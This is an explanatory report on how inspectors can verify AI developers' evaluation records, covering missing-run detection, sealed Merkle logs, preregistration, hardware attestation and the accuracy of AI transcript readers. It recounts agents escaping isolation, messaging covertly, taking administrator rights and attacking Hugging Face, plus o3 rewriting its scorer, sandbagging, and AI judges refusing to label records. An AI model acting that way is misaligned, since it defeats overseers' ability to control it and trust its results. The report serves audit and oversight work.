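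An API is the interface through which software sends requests to a model. The developer normally runs the API for its own model, so it can change the log that would be most useful for counting runs. A log kept by another company is more trustworthy. If the developer used another company's model to grade every reply, that company may have a record of each grading request, including those for runs now missing from the developer's records.

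Bills from a cloud company are hard for the developer to alter, but they can help check only some of the claims. A developer that dropped 14.3% of its runs would have paid for about 17% more machine time than its submission accounts for, assuming the dropped runs were of ordinary length. An inspector might notice that difference if the bill separates evaluation from training. Ten missing runs would be only 0.01% of the total, a difference too small to distinguish from the effect of a slow network.

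Even the developer's own logs are worth checking, especially if different teams run them. An employee who can delete transcripts may have to persuade someone else to edit the scheduler's log. This separation protects less well against a decision by senior managers to leave runs out. A list of runs would be more trustworthy if the developer fixed it before knowing the results, for example by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of it.

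Inspectors can also use two incomplete lists to estimate how many runs are missing from both. Suppose the scheduler's log contains 98,000 runs and the storage log 97,000, with 95,060 runs in both. The storage log therefore includes 97% of the runs in the scheduler's log. If it also includes 97% of all runs, there were 97,000 / 0.97, or 100,000, in total. The two lists together contain 99,940, so about 60 runs are missing from both. Ecologists use this method to estimate animal populations from repeated trapping. It works only if being missing from one list makes a run neither more nor less likely to be missing from the other. If the developer deleted the same runs from both lists, the estimate would be too low.

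### Signs inside the submission

The submission itself may contain signs of missing runs. If the software numbers runs in sequence and the last transcript is number 116,700, a submission of 100,000 transcripts has gaps in the numbering. A file may be labeled as the third attempt at a task when the submission has no first or second. Tasks that should have 200 attempts may have only 187. If the tasks with the fewest attempts are also the ones agents solve most often, the developer may have dropped successes.

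These checks take almost no effort, so the inspector should run them on the whole submission. Each sign can have an innocent cause. For example, a scheduler may assign numbers to jobs that never start, and engineers often use the first few attempts to test their software. The inspector should ask for a written explanation and check whether other records support it.

The absence of internal signs of missing runs, such as gaps in numbering, is weak evidence that a submission is complete, because the developer can renumber its files before handing them over. Many systems also identify each run by a long random string instead of a number, so a deleted run leaves no gap. Internal signs can reveal that runs are missing, but confirming that none are requires an independent reference list.

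### Tracing messages at OpenAI

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) contains a real test for missing transcripts. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying how its agents came to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In July 2026 OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents try to exploit flaws in software. The agents were meant to be isolated from each other, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages through an internal store of software packages, and about 700 joined the attack.

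OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts. It had selected them by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internal systems or the flaws the agents had used. It also supplied a copy of the message board, which held more than 70,000 messages and files. Each message came from an agent's run, so the investigators could use the board to look for runs missing from the transcripts.

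They drew 100 messages at random, leaving out files, and judged that 15 of them concerned the attack. They could trace only three of the 15 to an agent among the 285 transcripts. OpenAI searched more carefully and found six. It then repeated the test with 2,000 random messages, about 300 of which clearly concerned the attack, and traced 25% of those to the 285 transcripts.

The larger test was needed because 15 messages are too few to estimate coverage precisely. If six of 15 are traceable, the 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from 16% to 68%, so the investigators might have had most of the relevant records or very few. If 25% of about 300 are traceable, the interval is roughly 20% to 30%. The investigators could also tell from the number of attackers that the set was incomplete, since 285 transcripts could not include 700 agents.

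A search for signs of intrusion is likely to find interesting transcripts, but it can miss those with signs the searchers didn't already know about. At the investigators' request, OpenAI then used a much simpler rule. It searched the ExploitGym transcripts from 7 to 13 July for the message board's location followed by the two letters that agents put at the start of their messages. This search found 1,196 transcripts, 1,074 from an unreleased research model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model. After adding the earlier set and removing duplicates, the investigators had about 1,300 transcripts.

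They then drew another 100 random messages from the same week and searched the larger set for the action that had produced each one. They used AI agents for the search because the messages did not include the identifiers of the runs they came from.

| Result of the search | Messages |
|---|---|
| Found the agent and the action that wrote the message | 93 |
| Found the likely agent, but its transcript ended before the message | 3 |
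| Found the agent, but a reset had erased that part of its transcript | 2 |
| Found the likely agent, but not the action, for unknown reasons | 1 |
| Found an agent that probably wrote a script that sent the message | 1 |
| Found no agent | 1 |

The rows add up to 101, so one of the counts must be off by one. METR concluded that the agents in its transcripts produced "well over 95%" of the activity on the board, and that the transcripts contained a bit over 90% of that activity. Both are reasonable best estimates, but the sample alone supports slightly weaker claims. With one message in 100 untraced, the inspector can be 95% confident that at most about 4.7% of messages came from agents outside the set. With 93 actions found, the inspector can be equally confident that the transcripts contain at least about 87% of the activity.

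The test also measured coverage of messages, not agents. An agent that sent 500 messages was 500 times as likely to appear in the sample as one that sent a single message. If the set lacked 12 agents that had each sent one of the roughly 63,000 messages, the test would have had only a 2% chance of revealing the gap. An inspector who cares about every agent, as for claim B, would have to sample from a complete list of agents.

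The message board was a good reference list in that the agents, rather than OpenAI's staff, wrote it. But the agents could interfere with it, because by 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied the board, they had gained administrator rights over the system it ran on. METR thought it unlikely that they had altered the board in any way that mattered, but could not rule it out. The test also did not cover the other channels agents used to communicate, though METR's searches suggested that these carried only a small share of the messages.

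### Accidental and deliberate gaps

None of this is evidence that OpenAI deliberately left anything out. OpenAI stated that the transcripts were unredacted, and the investigators noticed no sign of redaction. OpenAI's own test produced the strongest evidence that its first set was inadequate, and the company supplied the larger set a few days later. It had earlier explained that reconstructing all the relevant data would take much more time. The case shows that a selection made in good faith can miss about three-quarters of the relevant activity.

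A reverse test shows that a run is missing, but not why. The inspector can start by checking whether a proposed explanation accounts for the size of the gap. At OpenAI, resets of the agents' computing environments had erased parts of many transcripts. From the timing and length of these resets, METR separately estimated that they had erased about 3% to 4% of the agents' activity after the agents found the board. That was consistent with the number of messages METR had failed to trace. If resets could explain only a tenth of the missing activity, the inspector would have to look for another cause.

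If another record preserves the results of the missing runs, those results can also help show whether the runs disappeared by accident. Suppose agents solved 40% of all attempts at the tasks in claim C, and the inspector recovers the scores of ten missing runs from a grader's log. If the runs disappeared by accident, about four of the ten should be successes, and the chance that all ten are successes is about one in 10,000. The dates when runs disappeared can help too, because a disk failure destroys good and bad results on the same day, while someone who is improving a score is likely to delete runs after the grader has marked them.

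Losing ten runs at random barely weakens even claim B. If one agent in 100,000 tried to leave its sandbox, there is a one in 10,000 chance that its run would be among the ten lost. But accidental losses are not always random. At OpenAI, several agents appear to have crashed or disabled their own runs while experimenting with ways to tamper with the systems around them. An agent that tries to leave its sandbox may also be more likely to crash it, leaving a truncated transcript or none. If a developer says the missing runs crashed, the inspector should therefore read whatever remains of them before reading ordinary runs.

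## Fixing the list of runs before the results are known

Most reference lists exist for other purposes, such as billing, and the developer often controls them. A developer could instead create a list for the inspector and fix its contents before anyone knows which runs are inconvenient.

### From a plan to a sealed list

The developer first registers the evaluation by giving an outsider a dated description of what it is about to run. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) proposes a template for behavioural experiments on AI models. The researcher states the exact model version, the full text of the prompts, the settings, the limit on retries, the prompt and version of any AI grader, and how refused or malformed replies will be treated. These details can determine the result. Vaccaro tried 2,430 ways of testing whether models' answers drift towards a number they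 have just been shown, as people's answers do. Depending on the method, the answers seemed to move strongly towards the number, away from it or not at all.

For claim C, the registration would list 500 tasks with 200 attempts at each, so the inspector would expect 100,000 runs. The developer can still deal with problems if it registers its rule for handling them beforehand. For example, it could promise to repair any task on which more than 5% of attempts crash and rerun all 200 attempts at that task.

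The software then gives each run a number at launch and sends the number to the outsider before the agent acts. A run that crashes keeps its number. If someone later deletes ten runs in which agents tried to leave the sandbox, ten of the outsider's numbers will have no transcript.

When a run ends, the software hashes the transcript, which turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, and with a good hash function nobody knows a practical way to make a different file that matches it. The software should add a long random string to each transcript before hashing it. Otherwise, someone who saw the fingerprint of a short refusal could guess the wording and check the guess by hashing it.

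The developer next combines the fingerprints in a Merkle tree, hashing them in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, until a single fingerprint, the root, remains. *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (2026) explains that changing even one bit of one record produces a different root. The developer gives the outsider the root and the number of transcripts. A root is typically 32 bytes, and nobody can learn anything about the transcripts from it, so secrecy is a poor reason for the developer to refuse to share it.

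The developer can still alter a transcript after the run ends and before lodging the root. If it lodges a root once a month, staff have weeks to look at the results and remove the bad ones. If it lodges one every hour, they would have to do this within the hour or build the deletion into the software. Frequent hashing takes little computing time. If the 100,000 agent runs took up 400 gigabytes, a processor hashing 500 megabytes a second would need about 13 minutes for all of them.

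### An example with four transcripts

Suppose four transcripts have the fingerprints 17, 42, 58 and 93. To keep the arithmetic short, this example combines two numbers by multiplying the left one by 3 and the right one by 7, adding the results and keeping the last two digits. The first pair gives 3 × 17 + 7 × 42 = 345, which becomes 45. The second pair gives 825, which becomes 25. Combining 45 and 25 gives 310, so the root is 10. The developer files "10, four transcripts" with a regulator.

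An agent tries to leave its sandbox in transcript 3. The developer later either rewrites that transcript, which changes its fingerprint from 58 to 61, or removes it and closes the gap in the list.

| What the developer hands over | Fingerprints | Left pair | Right side | Root |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original records | 17, 42, 58, 93 | 45 | 25 | 10 |
| Transcript 3 altered | 17, 42, 61, 93 | 45 | 34 | 73 |
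| Transcript 3 removed | 17, 42, 93 | 45 | 93 | 86 |

The inspector recalculates the root, gets 73 or 86 instead of 10, and knows that the records have changed. Replacing transcript 3 with a cleaner rerun would normally change the root too. A forger could quickly find altered records that still give 10, because this toy rule has only 100 possible roots. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, has about 10⁷⁷ possible roots.

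The inspector can also check one transcript without having the others. To check transcript 3, the inspector hashes it to get 58, and the developer supplies two more numbers, 93 and 45. Combining 58 with 93 gives 25, and combining 45 with 25 gives 10, which matches the lodged root. For two million transcripts, the developer would supply 21 fingerprints, or 672 bytes, for each transcript the inspector reads. An inspector who samples 300 refusals can confirm that all 300 were in the sealed set while the rest stay on the developer's machines.

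### Public logs

A root protects the records only if the developer cannot replace it. *Fine-Grained Traceability* puts roots on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single participant can rewrite unnoticed. With only one developer and one regulator, emailing the root to the regulator would work nearly as well.

If many people need to rely on the records, a public log is better. The best-known example is Certificate Transparency, which publicly logs the certificates that browsers use to check that a website is genuine. An organisation that issues a false certificate could help a criminal impersonate a bank, but the bank can search the logs for certificates in its name that it never requested. *Right to History* (2026) reports that the system now covers billions of certificates.

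These logs are append-only, so the operator can add entries but cannot change or remove old ones without detection. *VCT* (2026) describes how outsiders can check that a certificate is in the log and that a newer root extends an older one. In the example, suppose the developer adds four more transcripts with a combined fingerprint of 64. The new root is 3 × 10 + 7 × 64 = 478, or 78. Anyone who kept the old root of 10 can ask for the 64 and confirm that the two give 78, which shows that the first four records are still in place. The proofs stay small as the log grows. *Right to History* cites earlier research in which a log of 80 million events needed only 3 kilobytes of proof.

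A dishonest operator could still show one version of the log to the regulator and another to the public. Both versions would pass these checks, so the observers have to compare the roots they received. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) describes a tamper-evident log of an AI system's policy decisions, with no public service or outside witnesses, and calls it only "a local evidence mechanism". A Merkle tree that a developer keeps on its own servers has the same limitation.

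*VCT* argues that such logs are not directly suited to chatbot conversations, partly because users go back and branch off, which changes the records. Evaluation transcripts are easier to log because each is final when the run ends. *NovaFabric* (2026) presents software that seals the record of a whole agent run with a signature and a trusted timestamp, then adds it to a Merkle log. The signing methods are established, but applying them to complete agent runs is new.

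### What a commitment leaves open

A commitment proves that the registered records have not changed since the developer submitted the root. The developer could still have left some runs unregistered, and a transcript could already have been inaccurate when the software hashed it.

The inspector still has to read a sample for errors, because a fingerprint can seal a faulty record. It would seal an incomplete transcript if the logging software dropped the step in which an agent tried to leave its sandbox, or a wrong score if the grader mislabelled a compliance as a refusal. But a program can find missing runs by comparing the whole submission with the sealed list. If a fingerprint has no transcript, the inspector can count the missing run as an error under the rule agreed for lost records.

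If registration were left to staff, they could easily skip it. The developer could instead enforce it automatically by having the program that loads the model request a launch number from the log and start only after receiving one. *Atlas* (2025) describes a related system in which software on the machines that build a model signs a record of each step and submits it to an append-only log. Extending this to evaluations would stop an engineer from running extra attempts on the same machines without registering them.

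Fixing the list of runs in advance would not stop a developer from first testing a copy of the model on other hardware. The developer could privately try five sets of harmful requests, register only the one with the lowest compliance rate and run it again in full view. Every registered record would be genuine, but claim A would rest on the easiest of the five sets.

Vaccaro discusses the objection that researchers can explore widely and register only what worked. The template asks them to disclose how many prompts and models they tried beforehand and whether early results shaped the final plan. Researchers can lie, but making a specific false statement is riskier than disclosing nothing. An inspector could compare a developer's statement with its machine records, which might show large jobs shortly before registration.

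Horton and colleagues, whom Vaccaro quotes, doubt that preregistration helps much when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, since anyone can rerun it. Vaccaro replies that cheap experiments make it easier to search for a favorable result without disclosing the search. This reply is stronger for a developer's evaluations, because outsiders often cannot rerun them.

### Ballot manifests

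Election auditors also need a list that does not depend on the system they are checking. They draw their sample using a ballot manifest, which lists how many paper ballots are in each batch. Relying on the voting software alone is risky. Hall and colleagues mention an election database in Humboldt County, California, that silently dropped 197 ballots.

Officials usually make an independent manifest by counting the ballots in every batch by hand. *Sublinear Risk-Limiting Audits from Direct Ballot Selection and Statistical Ballot Manifests* (Fuller, Harrison and Russell, 2026) estimates that this counting takes 95% to 99% of the audit time in large states at moderate margins. If officials skip the count, batch sizes that are wrong by a proportion similar to the winner's margin can invalidate the audit.

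Their alternative combines a trusted rough count with the voting machines' exact but untrusted figures. Officials weigh or measure the stacks of paper to estimate each batch's size to within about 10%, and check that the machines' figures are in that range. They then select some batches at random, with larger batches more likely to be chosen, and count those by hand. If all of them match the machines' figures, only a small share of the ballots is likely to be in batches with seriously wrong figures. The auditors include the remaining uncertainty in the audit's risk limit.

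Using a model of how long each job takes, the researchers estimate that in a California election with a 3% margin, this would cut the time for an audit that compares individual ballots with their electronic records by a factor of about 438. For audits that only tally a sample of ballots, they estimate a factor of 27.

An inspector of evaluation records could treat the developer's scheduler log as the exact but untrusted list and metered machine time as the rough check. The inspector would then pick tasks at random, with probability proportional to their listed runs, and count each task's runs from a source the developer cannot edit, such as an outside grader's log. If the counts matched the list for all 59 tasks in a sample, the inspector could be 95% confident that tasks with wrong counts made up less than 5% of the listed runs. That could be useful for claim C, but not for claim B, which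 has no margin for missing runs.

Fuller and colleagues also consider audits in which officials pick a paper ballot first and then look up its electronic record by an identifier printed on it. If several ballots share an identifier, they can all lead to the same accurate record, while invented records match no ballot and are never checked. Fuller and colleagues therefore include a test for duplicate identifiers in their audit. A developer could similarly run a task five times under one launch number and keep the transcript it liked best, so the service that issues the numbers must refuse to start a second run under the same number.

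### What registration did for clinical trials

Drug researchers have the most experience with registering plans in advance. A trial may measure dozens of outcomes, such as deaths, blood pressure and days in hospital, and some will look good by chance. If researchers choose which to report after seeing the data, they can make a useless drug look effective. Registers were meant to prevent this by recording planned outcomes on a public, dated page. ClinicalTrials.gov, which opened in 2000, now has more than half a million entries, according to Vaccaro.

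In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked whether articles on published trials reported the planned outcomes. They examined all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published between 19 October and 30 November 2015. For each trial, they compared the outcomes in the article with those in the protocol or registry entry dated before the trial began. They accepted any change that the article declared, and sent the journal a letter of correction when they found an undeclared one.

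Of the 67 trials, 58 (87%) required a letter to the journal about misreported outcomes. The articles correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes, which are meant to decide whether the treatment worked, and 55% of the secondary ones. They also included 365 undeclared new outcomes, an average of more than five per trial. The journals published only 23 of the 58 letters, and the *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter they received. All five journals had endorsed reporting guidelines that require authors to declare such changes.

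Switching continued despite registration, but registration made it visible. The study had no comparison group of unregistered trials, so it cannot show how much switching registration prevented. It covered six weeks at five journals, and the rates varied widely from journal to journal. The researchers also recorded changes without judging whether each had misled anyone. Vaccaro cites evidence that preregistered studies in the social and behavioural sciences tend to report smaller effects and more null results. This is consistent with registration reducing bias, but careful researchers may also be more likely to register.

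Each trial took Goldacre and colleagues between one and seven hours to check, partly because the same outcome could appear under different names. A developer could spare inspectors much of this work by registering its plan in a form that a program can compare with the submission. The rejected letters are a harder problem. Some editors defended the changes, and the *New England Journal* said it used its own judgement about which outcomes to report. An AI inspector who finds that a developer dropped a registered evaluation would need the right to publish that finding without the developer's consent.

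AI research has adopted little of this. *Reproducibility* (2025) notes that the field's research venues do not require preregistration. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, built a platform that collects published results for 5,816 models. Their reporting framework includes preregistration, but the platform has no fields for commitments made before a run or for pilot runs, because these rarely appear in published documents. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result, so readers usually cannot compare it with another party's.

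### Proving that an evaluation took place

More ambitious proposals are meant to show that a score came from the stated model. In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) used zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement without revealing the information behind it. The developer publishes a fingerprint of the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. For each test question, the developer then produces a proof that a model with that fingerprint gave the reported answer, without disclosing the weights. Users can later demand the same kind of proof for an answer they received, to check that the developer has not switched models.

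The method was far too slow for large models. For a tiny language model with 250,000 weights, one proof took 2,781 seconds (about 46 minutes) and required a 219-gigabyte file. Each token needs a separate proof, so a 100-token reply would take more than three days unless several machines shared the work. Checking a proof took less than three seconds. South and colleagues called the system "still extremely slow" and ruled out using it for leading models at the time.

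Later methods are faster. *TensorCommitments* (2026) lists 803 seconds for a zero-knowledge method called zkLLM and 0.1 seconds for its own method, which adds about 1% to a ten-second run of a 13-billion-weight model. The developers of the faster method made this comparison, and the two methods offer different assurances. *TensorCommitments* gives a statistical guarantee that depends partly on how many of the parties checking the work are honest.

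The other approach relies on a trusted execution environment, or enclave, which is a hardware-protected part of a computer that the machine's owner cannot read or alter through ordinary software. The chip can sign a statement, called an attestation, identifying the program running inside. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) had an auditor load the test and a developer load the encrypted model into an enclave, so neither had to reveal its material to the other. The enclave ran the test and published the score with a signed statement that tied the score to fingerprints of the model, the test program and the questions.

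Their prototype ran on ordinary processors instead of the graphics chips (GPUs) that normally run AI models. Generating 100,000 tokens cost $5.80, about 48 times the $0.12 it cost on a GPU. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times matches the cost of ordinary processors without the enclave. The enclave had too little memory for the full model, so the researchers used a compressed version of the 8-billion-weight Llama-3.1. Partly because of the compression, it scored 51.4% on a general knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the full version on a GPU. The attested score was therefore accurate for the compressed model but would understate what the full model can do.

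Newer chips have removed most of the slowdown. In *PAL*M*, Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) ran three uncompressed models of up to 8 billion weights on a GPU with its own protected mode. Recording and signing the evidence made the same knowledge test take 0.9% to 2.5% longer when the questions fitted in protected memory, and 7.7% to 11.2% longer when the program read them from disk, because it had to fingerprint each question as it used it. These figures exclude any slowdown from the protected mode itself. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports that, after tuning, models on a more recent generation of chips run "almost on par" with unprotected ones.

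Companies already use the technology to protect customers' data. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft service that runs models in protected machines and publishes which versions it has approved. The paper also notes that Anthropic has published its own technical approach. A company that can serve customers this way could presumably run some of its evaluations the same way.

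The machines' owners remain a weak point. Chantasantitam and colleagues exclude physical attacks, such as tapping the connection to a computer's memory or swapping its GPU. A developer with its own data centre has that access, so an inspector should prefer machines that belong to someone else. The inspector also has to trust the hardware's manufacturer. Running the test on several makes of hardware would reduce dependence on any one, but Schnabl and colleagues warn that a flaw in any one of them could then leak the model or the test.

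Attestation narrows the second gap in a commitment because it ties a result to a particular model and test program. It does not correct a wrong answer key or reveal how many times the developer ran the test. In *Attestable Audits*, the enclave publishes a signed statement when it starts, before anyone loads a model. If every such statement went into a public log, an abandoned test would appear as a start without a result, but trial runs on unprotected machines would not appear at all.

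The enclave in *Attestable Audits* releases only one overall score. To let an inspector read a sample, it would also need to publish the Merkle root of the transcripts and give the inspector access to them. Agents are harder to audit this way because both prototypes tested models on tasks such as answering questions and translating or summarising text, while the agents behind claim B run commands in a sandbox for hours. If the sandbox ran outside the protected machine, the developer could change what the agent saw or what its commands did, and the attestation would cover only the model's side of the exchange.

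## Errors in reading the sampled transcripts

The calculations so far assume that whoever reads a transcript judges it correctly. But a tired person can overlook an escape attempt at step 90 of a 100-step run, and an AI reader can mistake an ordinary download for one. A larger sample does not fix such mistakes, but an inspector can at least measure how often they happen and allow for them.

### Sensitivity and false positives

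A reader's sensitivity is the share of real errors that the reader recognises. The false-positive rate is the share of sound transcripts that the reader wrongly marks as errors. Specificity, a term from medical testing, is 100% minus the false-positive rate.

If a share p of the refusals in claim A are wrong and the reader's sensitivity is s, the reader will find an error in a randomly chosen refusal with probability s × p. Three hundred clean readings therefore limit s × p, not p, to about 1%. With a sensitivity of 80%, up to 1.25% of the refusals could be wrong, or about 23,600 instead of 18,900. The inspector would need about 375 clean readings to bring the limit on p back to 1%.

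Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, adjusted their sample sizes for the reader's sensitivity, which is the share of flawed transcripts the reader catches. To show that fewer than 5% of a benchmark's transcripts contain a given flaw, a perfect reader needs to read about 60 transcripts without finding it. A person with a sensitivity of 80% needs to read about 75, and an AI reader with a sensitivity of 50% needs to read about 120.

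For claim B, the number of readings needed to find at least one of d escape attempts becomes

n = N × (1 − b^(1/d)) / s

If there are ten attempts among 100,000 runs, a reader who recognizes 80% of the attempts they read needs to read about 32,000 runs for a 95% chance of finding at least one, compared with about 26,000 for a perfect reader. If there is only one attempt, the first reader has at most an 80% chance of finding it, even after reading every run.

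False positives cause the most trouble when real cases are rare. Suppose an AI reader with 80% sensitivity and a 5% false-positive rate screens all 100,000 runs, ten of which contain an escape attempt. It flags about eight of the ten, along with about 5,000 harmless runs, so only about one flag in 600 is real. Checking the flags at half an hour each would take 2,500 hours, compared with 13,000 hours to read a random sample of 26,000 runs.

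A reader's false positives can also cause a sound claim to be rejected. If the reader wrongly marks one in 200 correct refusals as an error, a sample of 600 will seem to contain three errors on average, and a plan that allows none will reject perfect records about 95% of the time. A second person should check every apparent error before the inspector counts it. This removes most false positives but recovers none of the missed errors, because nobody rereads the transcripts that the first reader passed.

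A colleague can measure the readers' sensitivity by planting known errors, as in the test of a statistical screen. If the readers catch 40 of 50, the estimated sensitivity is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of 66% to 90%. At 66%, 300 clean readings would support an upper bound of only about 1.5%. Planted errors may also be easier to spot than real ones. Mohl and colleagues created artificial cases by giving agents the answers to their tasks. AI readers almost always flagged the agents that had been told to reveal this, but many of the other agents did the task honestly and left no clear sign that they had the answer.

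Real errors are a better test, but they are hard to collect. The researchers wanted about 100 confirmed cases of each flaw. Finding that many would require reading about 1,000 transcripts if 10% have the flaw, but all 100,000 if only 0.1% do, as in the test the inspector set for claim B.

### Correcting an estimate for reading errors

Suppose an AI reader flags 6% of the agent runs for cheating. Some flags are false and some cheating has no flag, so the true rate could be higher or lower than 6%. If the true rate is p, the sensitivity s and the false-positive rate f, the share of runs the reader flags is

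q = s × p + f × (1 − p)

Solving for p gives

p = (q − f) / (s − f)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after the researchers who published it in 1978. With a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%, the true rate is (0.06 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05), or about 1.3%. In 100,000 runs, the reader would flag about 1,070 of about 1,330 real cases and raise about 4,930 false alarms.

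When real cases are rare, the estimate depends heavily on the false-positive rate. If 6% of transcripts are flagged, sensitivity is 80% and the false-positive rate is 5%, the estimate is that agents cheated in 1.3% of runs. With a false-positive rate of 4%, the estimate would be 2.6%, and with 6%, it would be zero. To measure a false-positive rate of 5% to within one percentage point, the inspector needs about 1,800 transcripts that people have confirmed are free of cheating. An error in sensitivity matters less. If sensitivity were 60% instead of 80%, the estimate would rise only from 1.3% to 1.8%.

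The two rates must also come from transcripts like those the inspector is checking. Mohl and colleagues found that their AI readers wrongly flagged almost every transcript from CVE-Bench, a hacking benchmark, for giving agents access to the answer. The benchmark requires agents to look for information that someone has tried to hide, and the readers treated this as a leak. An inspector who had measured the false-positive rate on customer-service tasks would have concluded that nearly all the hacking results were invalid.

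### How accurate AI readers are

METR's MALT dataset is one of the few public collections for testing AI readers against human judgement. It contains records of leading models working on METR's software and research tasks, and people have labelled some of the records for misbehaviour. METR first tested AI readers on it in October 2025. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) repeated the tests a year later with two of the original models and three newer ones, including GPT-6 Astra and Opus 4.8.

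At a 5% false-positive rate, the best readers caught nearly all the reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to get a better score, and about 80% of the sandbagging, in which an agent hides what it can do. Hall and Thompson conclude that the readers they tested are very useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is, but not when someone needs to catch nearly every case.

If agents sandbagged in 1,000 of 100,000 runs, a reader who catches 80% of sandbagged runs and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones would flag 800 sandbagged runs and 4,950 honest ones. An inspector who knew both error rates could work back to the correct total of 1,000. But the reader would still have missed 200 sandbagged runs, and about six out of seven flags would be false.

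Readers could miss more sandbagging in practice than these figures suggest, because most of the examples are artificial. Their creators typically told a model to sabotage its task and then edited the instruction out of its reasoning. A model that sandbagged without being told to might leave fewer clues. Some of the reward hacking was also easy to recognise. In one run that every AI reader caught, OpenAI's o3 changed the function that scored its work and wrote in its reasoning that the official scorer would now treat every submission as correct.

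Mohl and colleagues found much more variation. They wrote instructions for detecting four flaws in agent benchmarks, gave them to GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and compared the results with human judgements of transcripts the models had not seen during development.

| Flaw | GPT-5.4: sensitivity | GPT-5.4: false positives | Sonnet 4.6: sensitivity | Sonnet 4.6: false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
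| The agent could see the answer | 70% | 16% | 42% | 5% |
| The required answer format was unclear | 25% | 3% | 45% | 11% |
| The answer was easy to guess | 93% | 14% | 44% | 6% |
| Tools were broken | 74% | 11% | 17% | 8% |

Neither model was better throughout, so an inspector cannot choose a reader by its general reputation. The figures are also imprecise. People confirmed only ten transcripts with broken tools, and the 95% interval for GPT-5.4's sensitivity to that flaw runs from 42% to 100%. The human graders could see the AI readers' results when they judged these transcripts, which may have made graders and readers agree more often. The researchers did little to optimise the readers and regard the results as a reasonable lower bound.

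Many mistakes came from misunderstanding what a test was for. CORE-Bench, for example, deliberately leaves software for the agent to install, and GPT-5.4 often reported the missing software as a fault. In a simulated customer-service test, GPT-5.4 wrongly reported that the customer had leaked the answer by telling the agent an order number. An inspector should therefore give AI readers the benchmark's documentation as well as the transcript.

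A second reader helps only if the two readers miss different things. For transcripts in which the agent could see the answer, the two models together flagged 75% of the confirmed cases. If their misses had been independent, the figure would have been about 83%. For the other three flaws, the combined sensitivity was close to what independence would predict. Flagging a transcript whenever either model flags it also increases false alarms, from 16% to 20% in the first row of the table.

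The choice of transcripts for human checking also limits what the check can show. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, used AI readers to look for signs that a model knew it was in a test. They compared these readers with human labels on 65 transcripts, all of which at least one version of the reader had flagged. This comparison can show which version agrees best with people, but not cases that every version missed.

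### Disagreements about what counts

Two readers can disagree without either making a mistake. In the pilot for *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026), a multilingual safety study, replacing one AI judge with another raised the measured rate of unsafe compliance from 6.4% to 17.4%. The first judge marked 152 replies as unsafe. The second marked 147 of those and 266 others.

The second judge's list included almost all of the first judge's cases. If the judges had made random mistakes, each would have found many cases that the other missed. The overlap suggests that the second judge had a lower threshold, perhaps for how much practical detail makes an answer harmful. The same proportional increase would raise the rate in claim A from 0.5% to about 1.4%, above the 1% the inspector was willing to accept.

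The Rogan–Gladen formula cannot settle this, because it requires a correct answer for each transcript. The inspector has to go back to the definition of an error and decide how much detail counts as compliance. Comparisons are less sensitive to the threshold. In the same pilot, one version of the requests produced 11.5 percentage points more unsafe replies than another according to the original judge, and 9.9 points more after the switch. If the same judge read both models' transcripts, an inspector can therefore put more trust in a finding that one model complies more often than in either model's rate.

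Ahlqvist and colleagues found a similar disagreement over whether Opus 4.8 had obeyed users when it should have followed the developer's instructions. In one set of transcripts, the Opus 5 judge never scored the severity of this behaviour above 4 out of 10, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored it 5 or higher 17 times. The researchers averaged the two scores, which hides the disagreement. An inspector should send such transcripts to a person.

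The disagreement can also begin before anyone reads a transcript. In some evaluations, one AI model invents the test scenarios and others score the results. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) varied the background material they gave the scenario-writing model. In one pairing of models, adding transcripts from a related benchmark raised the average reward-hacking score from 1.7 to 6.1 out of 10. Supplying only the abstract of the benchmark's paper produced most of that increase. In another pairing, adding a real software project lowered the score from 4.8 to 1.3. The three judges agreed moderately well, with a Krippendorff's alpha between 0.63 and 0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level.

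These results show that the scenarios themselves can move a score by several points, so an inspector who receives such a score should ask which other set-ups the developer tried. The results do not show that any transcript was misread.

### Transcripts that a reader does not score

AI readers sometimes refuse to read a transcript, or give an answer that the inspector's software cannot interpret. Hall and Thompson also wanted to test Fable 5 and Opus 5, but both models refused to label the records. The researchers suspect that a different prompt would have worked, but they kept METR's wording to make the results comparable. Slater and colleagues replaced their first judge, Claude Sonnet 5, because it refused so often.

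Unread transcripts are rarely a random selection, so leaving them out can bias the results. In *JudgeSense* (2026), a study of how wording affects AI judges, one judge declined a quarter of the items in one test, while another declined none of them. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), which tested judges on an AI dental coach, found that missing scores clustered in particular judges and measures and, for one judge, in longer prompts. Running two of the judges again on their missing items produced the same gaps.

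The pattern could be especially damaging for claim A, because a reader is more likely to refuse a transcript that contains real instructions for making a weapon than one in which the tested model declined to give them. The transcripts it refuses may therefore include most of the errors the inspector is looking for.

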